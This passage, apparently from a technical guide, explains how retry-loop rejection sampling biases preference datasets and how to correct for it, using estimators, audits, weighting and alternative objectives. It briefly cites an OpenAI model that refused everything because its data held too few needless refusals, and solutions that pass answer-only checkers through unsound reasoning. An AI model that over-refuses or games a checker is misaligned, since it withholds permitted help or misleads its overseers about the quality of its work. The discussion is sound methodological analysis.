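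A first attempt says little about any single prompt. For that, the developer can fix a number of successes $K$, at least 2, and keep sampling until the model reaches it. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

$$\hat{p} = \frac{K-1}{n-1}$$

is then unbiased. The last attempt is always a success, because that is what stopped the sampling, and the formula leaves it out of both counts. To check this, note that sampling stops at attempt $n$ with probability $\binom{n-1}{K-1}p^K(1-p)^{n-K}$. Multiplying by the estimate turns the binomial coefficient into $\binom{n-2}{K-2}$, so

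$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = p\sum_{n=K}^{\infty}\binom{n-2}{K-2}p^{K-1}(1-p)^{n-K} = p.$$

The sum is 1 because its terms are the probabilities that success number $K-1$ arrives on attempt $n-1$. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) states that this estimator also has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator under this stopping rule.

Two successes in 11 attempts give an estimate of 0.1, whereas the plain ratio would give 0.18. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 0.12 by Haldane's approximate variance formula, compared with 0.03 when the same estimate comes from ten successes in 91 attempts.

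In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), Haldane fixes the number of successes instead of the number of attempts for a practical reason. Counting 1,000 blood cells measures a common type more precisely than most purposes need, but is barely enough to distinguish a frequency of 1% from one of 2%. When the frequency is low, a standard error of a tenth of the true value takes about 100 successes. At a pass rate of 1%, that means about 10,000 draws, so developers will usually be able to reach this accuracy for only a few prompts.

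The ratio $n/K$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/p$, even when $K = 1$, because each of the $K$ successes takes $1/p$ draws on average. Its reciprocal, $K/n$, is a biased estimate of $p$, as the 0.26 above shows.

#### What a cap changes

Neither result holds if the developer caps the number of samples per prompt and ignores the prompts that hit the cap. With $p = 0.1$, $K = 2$ and a cap of 8, only 19% of prompts reach two successes, and Haldane's estimates for those prompts average 0.28.

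A general method used in *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* also removes the bias in the estimate of $p$ here. It starts with the result of the first attempt, which is an unbiased estimate of $p$, and replaces it with the probability that the first attempt succeeded given the final counts. If sampling stopped at success number $K$, the last attempt was a success and the other $K-1$ successes are equally likely to be anywhere among the first $n-1$ attempts, which gives Haldane's formula, $(K-1)/(n-1)$. If sampling reached the cap of $N$ attempts with only $k$ successes, every order is equally likely and the probability is $k/N$. Applying the matching formula to each prompt, and keeping every prompt, gives an estimate whose expected value is exactly $p$.

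When draws are capped at $N$, $1/p$ has no unbiased estimator, because the average of any estimator stays finite as $p$ approaches zero, while $1/p$ grows without limit. A developer who caps draws should therefore report the capped attempts directly, for example as "no success in 128 draws", instead of an average waiting time.

### Telling chosen from rejected by surface features

Pass rates show which prompts the loop favours, but not whether the two responses in each pair differ in some irrelevant way. One test is to train a simple classifier to pick out the chosen responses from features such as length, punctuation and common words, then measure its accuracy on unseen prompts, where guessing would score 50%. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, used linear classifiers on word frequencies for two reasons that also apply here. People can read the weight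 on each word, and a high score from such a simple model can't come from sophisticated reasoning.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran this test on 2,830 pairs. One model wrote both responses, instructed to follow a user's rubric for the chosen response and to avoid it for the rejected one. A classifier that saw only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", was right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the topic. One that saw five measures of length, punctuation and vocabulary was right 62% to 65% of the time.

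Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the responses, but the scores are well above 50%. On arts questions, a classifier using only function words did about as well as GPT-5.1, which was right 65.5% of the time without seeing the user's profile, though the classifier had the advantage of training on similar pairs. They also had another model paraphrase every response, and the accuracy of six existing reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. Those models evidently didn't depend on the original wording, but a reward model trained on the pairs could still learn to depend on it.

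A classifier therefore shows that a shortcut exists in the data, but not that a trained model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test these separately. They have a language model propose surface patterns without seeing the labels, then keep the patterns that correlate with a label in both halves of the data. Next, they remove a pattern from a text without changing its meaning and check whether a trained classifier's prediction changes. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one classifier relied on 9 of 10 patterns and another on 6. The first stage also found surface patterns in RewardBench2, a preference dataset for testing reward models, but they didn't test whether a reward model used them.

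Simple averages, such as mean response length, can reveal differences between chosen and rejected responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) builds pairs from weak models, and its rejected responses were generally longer than the chosen ones, possibly because the weakest models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. In Tülu 3, an established preference dataset, the average lengths were 444 and 441 tokens. But similar averages don't rule out other differences, so they can't replace the classifier.

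The classifier also can't distinguish a useless habit from a useful one, since longer answers, for example, may actually be better. A developer who has both same-source and mixed pairs can run the classifier on each. The same-source pairs show which features the judge favours, and any extra accuracy on the mixed pairs probably comes from marks of the source.

### Auditing labels by number of attempts

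Of the three tests, only a human audit directly measures the judge's mistakes. Raters label a random sample of accepted responses without seeing the judge's label or the attempt number, and the developer compares error rates between early and late acceptances. In the earlier pool of 100 prompts, the predicted rates were 3% on the first draw and 57% on the eighth, so 50 responses from each group would be plenty to confirm a difference that large. Late acceptances are rare, so the developer should sample them more heavily, then weight each group by its real size to calculate the overall error rate.

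Some published audits select questions by how often the model succeeds, which is closely related to the number of attempts. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people check solutions with correct final answers for unsound reasoning. They found 32 questions that a small model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. A retry loop that checks only the final answer could select only unsound solutions as the chosen responses to these questions. Mang and colleagues selected the questions for this property, so the number doesn't show how common it is. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, audited several metrics by hand. Unsound solutions distorted pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of $N$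 attempts succeeds, more than they distorted the others.

The rejected responses need an audit too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation. The review finds that rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, so raters' time may be better spent on the responses these checkers reject.

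Dropped prompts can also have flawed tests or descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 coding tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation and so rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the figures don't show whether easier tasks have fewer flaws.

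In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), raters who didn't know the pass rates found that more than half of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. During reinforcement learning, the model's success rate stayed at 0.8% on the flawed never-solved tasks but reached 7.6% on the sound ones. A retry loop automatically drops most of these flawed tasks, but it keeps flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and for those the rejected response may be a correct fix.

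### Training on a random set of equal size

Neither test shows whether the selection changes the trained model. The developer has to check that by training one model on the filtered pairs and another on an equal number of pairs from a random set of prompts. The numbers must be equal because a filter also removes data, and training on less data can itself make a model worse.

The random set can only include prompts that produced a pair, so one approach is to run the loop once with a high cap, such as 128 draws. The filtered set consists of the pairs that appeared within the first 8 draws, and the random set is a sample of the same size from all the pairs. Pairs that appeared later probably contain more labelling errors, so it helps to audit them first. Otherwise, a worse result could come from bad labels instead of a different mix of prompts. The test questions should cover every category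 in the original pool, because a test with only questions like the surviving prompts would miss any damage to performance on the others.

Rao and colleagues' comparison of four equal-sized datasets, described earlier, is close to this design. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of responses per problem, which is some evidence that the mix of prompts mattered little for that model and task. But all four sets were filtered, so none was a random baseline.

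*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares training data with and without an audit. It trains models to judge mathematical solutions, using errors that another model flagged in invalid solutions. Checking the flagged errors before training raised the trained model's true-negative rate, the share of negative cases it classified correctly, from 84.8% to 89.6% on one benchmark. The gains on two others were 0.6 and 2.3 points. An audit changes the amount of data as well as its quality, so an unaudited set cut to the same size would make a better comparison.

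Training runs can also show which errors a filter misses. When *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* filtered tasks by pass rate, the share of groups in which every attempt failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3%. But flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved still contributed to training.

Small differences between runs are easy to overinterpret. If two models each solve about half of 500 test questions and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3 percentage points. The gap between Song and colleagues' two coding models is 3.6 points, barely larger than the standard error. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces this error, but the developer also needs several training runs with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance from one run to the next.

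## Correcting the bias by extra sampling, weighting or a different objective

A developer who finds that selection has distorted a dataset can sample more responses to the underrepresented prompts, give extra weight to the few examples from those prompts that remain, or switch to an objective that doesn't need pairs. The right choice depends on what the data should represent, and sometimes it is better to leave the selection uncorrected.

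### Drawing more responses to hard prompts

In 2024, Tong and colleagues proposed extra sampling to correct the bias towards easy problems that they had found in maths datasets. Their method, DART, gives each problem a quota of correct responses instead of a fixed number of tries. One version sets the quota at 40 for every problem. The other sets it in proportion to the share of responses that were wrong, from a minimum of one to 192 for the hardest problems. Both versions also cap the number of tries, because sampling would otherwise continue indefinitely on some problems.

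They fine-tuned four models on each version and on an ordinary filtered dataset. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples, all written by the same 7-billion-parameter maths model. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary filtering | 40 per problem | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
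| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |

The datasets were the same size, so this is good evidence that the mix of problems mattered for the two smaller general models. The other two models gained only about a point, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the maths those models had already seen in pretraining. All four models are old, and they were trained only on correct responses, not on contrastive pairs.

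Filling the quotas took many draws. A cap of 2,048 draws per problem would let over 90% of problems reach 40 correct responses, for a total of about 5 million draws. The difficulty-weighted version needs a cap of about 8,000 per problem and over 15 million draws in total for the same coverage. Tong and colleagues made about 150 million draws to get coverage above 95%, and they suggest that 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well.

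One of their side experiments matters for retry loops, which usually take one pair from each prompt. Guaranteeing at least one correct response to every problem in the ordinary dataset did little for accuracy on MATH, apparently because hard problems need several examples each. One example was enough to help on easy problems. In small difficulty-weighted datasets, guaranteeing one response per problem raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points.

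*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea by sampling in rounds. With the paper's example settings, the model writes 2 responses to every problem, then 10 more to each problem it hasn't solved, then 100 more to each one still unsolved. On average, a problem with a 1% pass rate ends up with 1.0 correct responses, one with a 10% pass rate ends up with 3.8, and one with a 90% pass rate ends up with 1.9. Giving every problem 112 tries would produce 1.1, 11 and 101.

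The rounds therefore even out the dataset with much less compute, but the training results are weak. When Liu and colleagues added this data to their training set, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.0% on MATH500 (three more problems out of 500) and fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME (one fewer out of 30). They didn't compare their method with ordinary rejection sampling.

Extra sampling repairs coverage, but it also collects more of the judge's mistakes, since the sampler continues until it has enough accepted responses, right or wrong. The earlier judge accepts 95% of desired responses and 2% of undesired ones. If the model truly solves a problem 1% of the time, about 27 of the 40 responses in that problem's quota will be wrong. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, the expected number of wrong responses is 0.1. The difficulty-weighted version adds more errors, because the problem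 solved 1% of the time would supply about 186 responses, about 126 of them wrong. A checker that compares final answers rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it accepts right answers reached by unsound reasoning.

Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, look for correct responses by building on failed ones. Their method, also called DART, finds steps in a failed solution where the model was uncertain, favouring early ones. The model writes a different step with access to the correct answer, then finishes the solution without that access. On 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed at its first attempt, up to eight such attempts solved 48%, compared with 35% for eight ordinary samples. Both methods used nearly the same computation per solved problem.

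Some of the gain comes from showing the model the answer. On MATH-500, the method recovered 170 problems when the model could see the answer and 155 or 158 when it could not, while resampling the same steps at random recovered 148. Models fine-tuned on the new solutions scored higher than models fine-tuned on ordinary samples in all six comparisons, but the training sets differed in size and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

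Aichberger and colleagues train only on the successful solutions. A developer could also pair each one with the failed solution it branched from. The two would share an opening, like a response and its minimal edit, but only the successful one would contain a step that the model generated with access to the answer.

### Weighting pairs by their chance of survival

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples in which some units were likelier to appear than others. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed estimating a population total by

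$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \in s} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k},$$

where $s$ is the sample, $y_k$ is the value for unit $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the probability that unit $k$ enters the sample. (Here $\pi$ is a probability, not a model.) Unit $k$ contributes $y_k/\pi_k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $y_k$. The factor $1/\pi_k$ is the unit's "design weight", in the terminology of *Chapter 4 Unequal probability sampling*, an online statistics text.

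For a retry loop, the probability of entering the dataset is the yield. In the pool of 100 prompts with a cap of 8, the weights work out as follows:

| Pass rate | Prompts | Expected pairs | Weight per pair | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 39.7 | 1.01 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 11.4 | 1.76 | 20 |

On average, the weights restore the original mix exactly. But about three pairs now carry 40% of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which hard prompts happened to survive. A common measure of the information left in a weighted sample is its effective size,

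$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx \frac{100^2}{593} \approx 17.$$

The 54 surviving pairs are therefore about as informative as 17 equally weighted ones, assuming the weights are unrelated to how variable each pair's contribution is. In about one run in 25, no hard prompt survives. The weighted total for the hard group averages 40 over many runs, but its standard deviation is 22.

A higher cap reduces this problem. With a cap of 128, a hard prompt's weight is only 1.4, and the 89 surviving pairs carry as much information as 87 equally weighted pairs. However, this cap requires about 3,200 draws instead of 545.

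#### Which target the weights restore

Weighting pairs by one over the yield, $1/Y_N(p)$, restores the mix of prompts but not the objective of ordinary reward training. An average pair contributes $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$ to the first DPO step, so this weighting gives the log-odds objective, the same as a loop with no cap. Optimising expected reward instead requires a weight of $p(1-p)/Y_N(p)$. With a cap of 8, a pair from a prompt with a 1% pass rate then gets about half the weight of a pair from one with a 50% pass rate, compared with 13 times the weight under $1/Y_N(p)$.

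The two corrections have opposite effects, so a developer has to choose the target first. The second is also much less noisy, since its 54 pairs have an effective sample size of 52. Both formulas assume that the model being trained wrote the pairs and that the developer knows the pass rates.

#### When the yield is zero or unknown

If the 40 hard prompts had a pass rate of exactly zero, none would survive to be weighted. Weighting requires what statisticians call positivity, which means that every unit has some chance of entering the sample. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty in reinforcement learning. It treats the verified solution to a hard problem as a description of the reasoning the model lacks, and has new problems written that need the same steps.

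Even when the yield is positive, the pass rate is usually unknown, and estimating it from the draws that produced the pair corrects very little of the bias. Suppose the developer makes all eight draws for every prompt. A hard prompt that survives will nearly always have one success, so its estimated pass rate is 12.5% and its weight is 1.5 instead of 12.9. The hard group's weighted total then averages under 5 instead of 40.

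Separate pilot draws avoid this bias, but after 100 of them, 37% of the hard prompts would still have no successes, so their estimated yield would be zero.

Weighting whole categories is easier. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, 31 of 400 medical questions produced a pair, so each of those pairs would get a weight of 400/31, or about 13. Each legal pair would get a weight of 3, and each pair on dangerous requests just over 1. This restores the original mix of categories without requiring estimates of individual pass rates. Within each category, however, prompts that the model answers inconsistently are still over-represented.

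Developers often clip large weights to reduce noise. Capping each weight at 5 in the 100-prompt pool raises the effective size from 17 to 37, but the hard prompts then have only 20% of the total weight, half their original share.

### Why a pair needs a joint probability

Some training systems discard responses as well as prompts, and they need a different weight because of the structure of the GRPO gradient. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that a simplified version of the gradient is an average over pairs of responses (a U-statistic). This version compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

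The proof takes two steps. First, the comparison with the average is itself an average of comparisons with individual responses:

$$r_i - \bar{r}_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(r_i - r_j).$$

Next, multiply by the response's gradient $s_i$ and average over the group. Responses $i$ and $j$ now appear together twice, once as $s_i(r_i - r_j)$ and once as $s_j(r_j - r_i)$. These add up to $(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j)$, so

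$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i s_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i}) = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, a term is zero unless one response passed and the other failed. The remaining terms give the gradient contrast from every possible contrastive pair in the group.

This suggests a simple weight for preference data. Suppose $k$ of eight responses pass, and the developer stores one random passing response with one random failing one. All $k(8-k)$ possible pairs are equally likely, so weighting the stored pair by $k(8-k)$ reproduces, on average, the sum over all of them. The weight is 7 if one response passed and 16 if four did. On the first DPO step, with pairs that the model itself wrote, these weights give the gradient of expected reward up to a constant. The developer only needs to count passes, but the batch must be complete, so this doesn't work for a loop that stops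 early.

Suppose the system saves computation by finishing only some responses. It finishes one with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.25, independently. Both rewards are available only 20% of the time, so their comparison needs a weight of 5. Using the inverse of just one response's probability would give a weight of 1.25 or 4, which is too low.

Multiplying the two probabilities works only if the choices are independent. If the system always finishes exactly four of eight responses at random, each has a probability of one half, but a given pair has a probability of

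$$\frac{4}{8}\cdot\frac{3}{7} = \frac{3}{14} \approx 0.21,$$

not 0.25.

*PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this correction. The model writes the opening of every response, small predictors estimate which responses will be right and how long they will be, and the system finishes each one with a chosen probability. It then divides each pair's term by $\rho_{ij}$, the probability that it finished both. The algebra is correct, because the system observes a pair with probability $\rho_{ij}$, so the weighted term is right on average. Without the weight, the average would be off by a factor of $\rho_{ij}$. The experiments are less useful, because two tables give very different errors for the version without the correction.

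As Nomand and colleagues note, the guarantee doesn't cover estimated or clipped weights, the division by the standard deviation in ordinary GRPO, or rules that always discard responses with a particular outcome. If the system scores the whole group before discarding any responses, each response's advantage is already fixed, so its individual probability of being kept is enough for the correction. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales prompts and responses in this way to recover the GRPO gradient. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) applies Horvitz-Thompson weights to individual tokens.

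### Learning from prompts with one kind of response

A developer can also keep the prompts that never produced a contrast. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on single responses labelled desired or undesired. Its loss for a desired response is

$$\lambda_D\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y) - z\big)\Big],$$

and for an undesired one it is

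$$\lambda_U\Big[1-\sigma\big(z - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

As in DPO, $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more likely training has made the response. The reference point $z$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall, and training treats it as a constant. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer compensate for unequal numbers of the two labels.

The effect on selection follows from the earlier pair derivation. At the start of training, $\log\rho_\theta$ and $z$ are both zero, so a desired response moves the parameters along $\frac{\beta}{4}\lambda_D\, s(y)$ and an undesired one along $-\frac{\beta}{4}\lambda_U\, s(y)$. A draw is desired with probability $p$, with an average gradient of $\nabla p/p$, and undesired with probability $1-p$, with an average gradient of $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The average contribution of one draw is therefore

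$$\frac{\beta}{4}\,(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)\,\nabla p.$$

If the developer draws the same number of samples for every prompt and keeps them all, each prompt gets the same weight on $\nabla p$, as in training on expected reward. Even a batch of eight failures contributes on average, because pushing the model away from them raises the pass rate slightly.

Training on unpaired data is noisier. Features shared by both responses in a pair cancel at once, but without pairs they cancel only over many draws, and less well once the model has moved away from the stored responses. For example, if all eight failures in a batch happen to be polite, training on that batch makes politeness less likely.

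Jung and colleagues introduced binary classifier optimisation, a successor to KTO, later in 2024. It uses the scaled log-ratio, minus a shift, as the score of an ordinary pass-or-fail classifier, and its loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. A developer who trains a separate reward model can similarly fit a classifier to every draw. Unlike pairs, pass-or-fail labels show how good a response is in absolute terms.

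Ranking responses by a graded score is another way to keep a prompt. Suppose a model meets each of five rubric criteria 40% of the time, independently. Only 1% of its responses meet all five, so a loop that draws eight responses and needs a full pass succeeds only 8% of the time. But more than 99.9% of the time, the eight responses won't all meet the same number of criteria, so ranking them by that number nearly always gives a pair. The best of the eight meets about 3.5 criteria on average. The pair can still teach the model which response is better, but fine-tuning directly on the chosen response would teach it to fail one or two criteria.

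### Accepting pairs at random and recording the odds

A strict cut-off gives some examples no chance of selection, so weighting cannot recover them. Random acceptance can avoid this. *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a shopping assistant to reason at length only when that helps. A response scores 1 if it makes the right tool call, minus a penalty for each sentence of reasoning. The penalty is proportional to the share of sampled responses that made the right call, so long reasoning is penalized more on easy requests. Shorter responses therefore score higher even when every response is right, but when every response is wrong, the penalty is zero and they all score zero.

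The method accepts a pair of responses with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{\text{rs}}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference for that request, and $\beta_{\text{rs}}$ controls how selective the method is. With $\beta_{\text{rs}} = 0.1$, it always accepts the pair with the largest difference and accepts one whose difference is 0.1 smaller 37% of the time.

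The system has already calculated this probability, so saving it would take almost no extra work. A developer could later use it to reweight the accepted pairs to represent all the candidates, or to imitate a different filter. Ge and colleagues don't mention doing either, and very small probabilities would limit what weighting could achieve. For example, if the largest difference in a group with both right and wrong calls is 1.1, two correct responses that differ by 0.1 would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance. Positivity would hold, since that chance isn't zero, but a dataset of ordinary size would contain almost no such pairs.

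Ge and colleagues trained models with and without random acceptance, and report that it made reasoning more selective and efficient than the length penalty and an extra loss term did on their own. The loss term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, was essential with DPO. Adding it raised accuracy from 63.8% to 89.2% and cut the share of cases in which the model reasoned first from 100% to 6.1%.

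#### A random second round

Retry loops could use the same principle by randomising which prompts get extra tries. Suppose the developer gives all 100 prompts eight draws, then picks a random quarter of those without a pair and keeps sampling them up to 128 draws. Pairs from the first round get a weight of 1, and pairs from the second get a weight of 4, because each prompt in the second round represents four that had no pair after the first.

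This design gives about 63 pairs and takes about 1,200 draws instead of 3,200. On average, the weighted mix of pairs matches what a cap of 128 on every prompt would produce, with 33% hard prompts. The pairs' effective size is about 41, compared with 17 when the first-round pairs are weighted by one over their yield. The developer knows the weights exactly, without estimating pass rates. A prompt with a pass rate of zero still gives no pairs, and second-round pairs need a closer check for labelling errors, especially since each has a weight of 4.

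### Whether to correct at all

The case for leaving the selection alone is that a model learns most from prompts it answers inconsistently. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 1%. *Prune as You Generate* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Bae and colleagues in which the learning signal is proportional to this variance. Its method abandons some partly written responses to bring each group closer to an even split of successes and failures. Standard group-based methods also give less weight to prompts with very high or very low pass rates. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the rationale as unreliable gradients from hard prompts and diminishing returns from easy ones. Some training evidence supports leaving the selection alone. For example, Song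 and colleagues' coding model did better when its data came only from tasks with both successes and failures.

But the variance argument is mostly about how much training signal each draw provides. A prompt with a 1% pass rate provides little per draw because it takes about 100 draws to find a contrast. That is not a reason to discard a pair the developer has already found and checked. In the simplest model from the earlier derivation, such a pair moves the log-odds as far as any other.

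Extra draws for one prompt also leave fewer for others. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* derives the best group size for a fixed number of responses as

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts and $c_3$ captures the part of the noise within a prompt that larger groups reduce. If $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, groups of eight are best. When prompts differ more, the developer should sample more of them, with fewer responses each. The formula applies to the simplified GRPO gradient, but a retry loop faces the same trade-off.

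Some methods favour certain prompts without excluding the rest. *DARE* (2026) estimates how often the model fails each prompt and samples mostly from those of medium difficulty. At one setting of its formula, a prompt the model fails 1% of the time would be chosen about one twenty-fifth as often as one it fails half the time. This is meant to keep easy skills from fading while still exposing the model to hard prompts. *DART-ES* (2026), which trains by testing randomly altered copies of a model, instead gives extra visits to problems that few of the copies solve. In its GSM8K runs, ordinary visits drifted towards easier problems as the model improved, while the extra visits stayed on problems with low but non-zero pass rates.

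The case for correction is strongest in safety training, where the missing examples may be the ones that matter most. A fault that appears in 1% of responses takes about 100 draws per pair, compared with three for a fault that appears in half of them. The common fault also affects 50 times as many responses, so if one pair reduces either fault by the same proportion, the rare one has to be about 1,700 times as harmful per occurrence to justify an equal share of the draws. Detailed help with a weapon is easily that much more harmful than a clumsy sentence, but many rare faults are not harmful enough to meet this threshold.

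None of the studies discussed here trains on both corrected and uncorrected pairs and then counts rare harmful failures. The closest evidence is the OpenAI model that refused everything because its training data had too few needless refusals among the bad examples. A small gap in the data can therefore do a lot of damage, though annotators' choices caused this one, not a cap on retries.

When a failure is rare, making it more common often takes fewer samples than waiting for it to occur. If an adversarial version of a prompt raises the failure rate from 1% to 20%, getting a failed response for a pair takes about five draws instead of 100. Both responses should come from the adversarial prompt, and the training example should include that prompt, so that the model doesn't just learn to recognise the side effects of the adversarial instruction. The resulting pairs represent adversarial requests,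 so the developer still needs to test whether the improvement carries over to ordinary ones.
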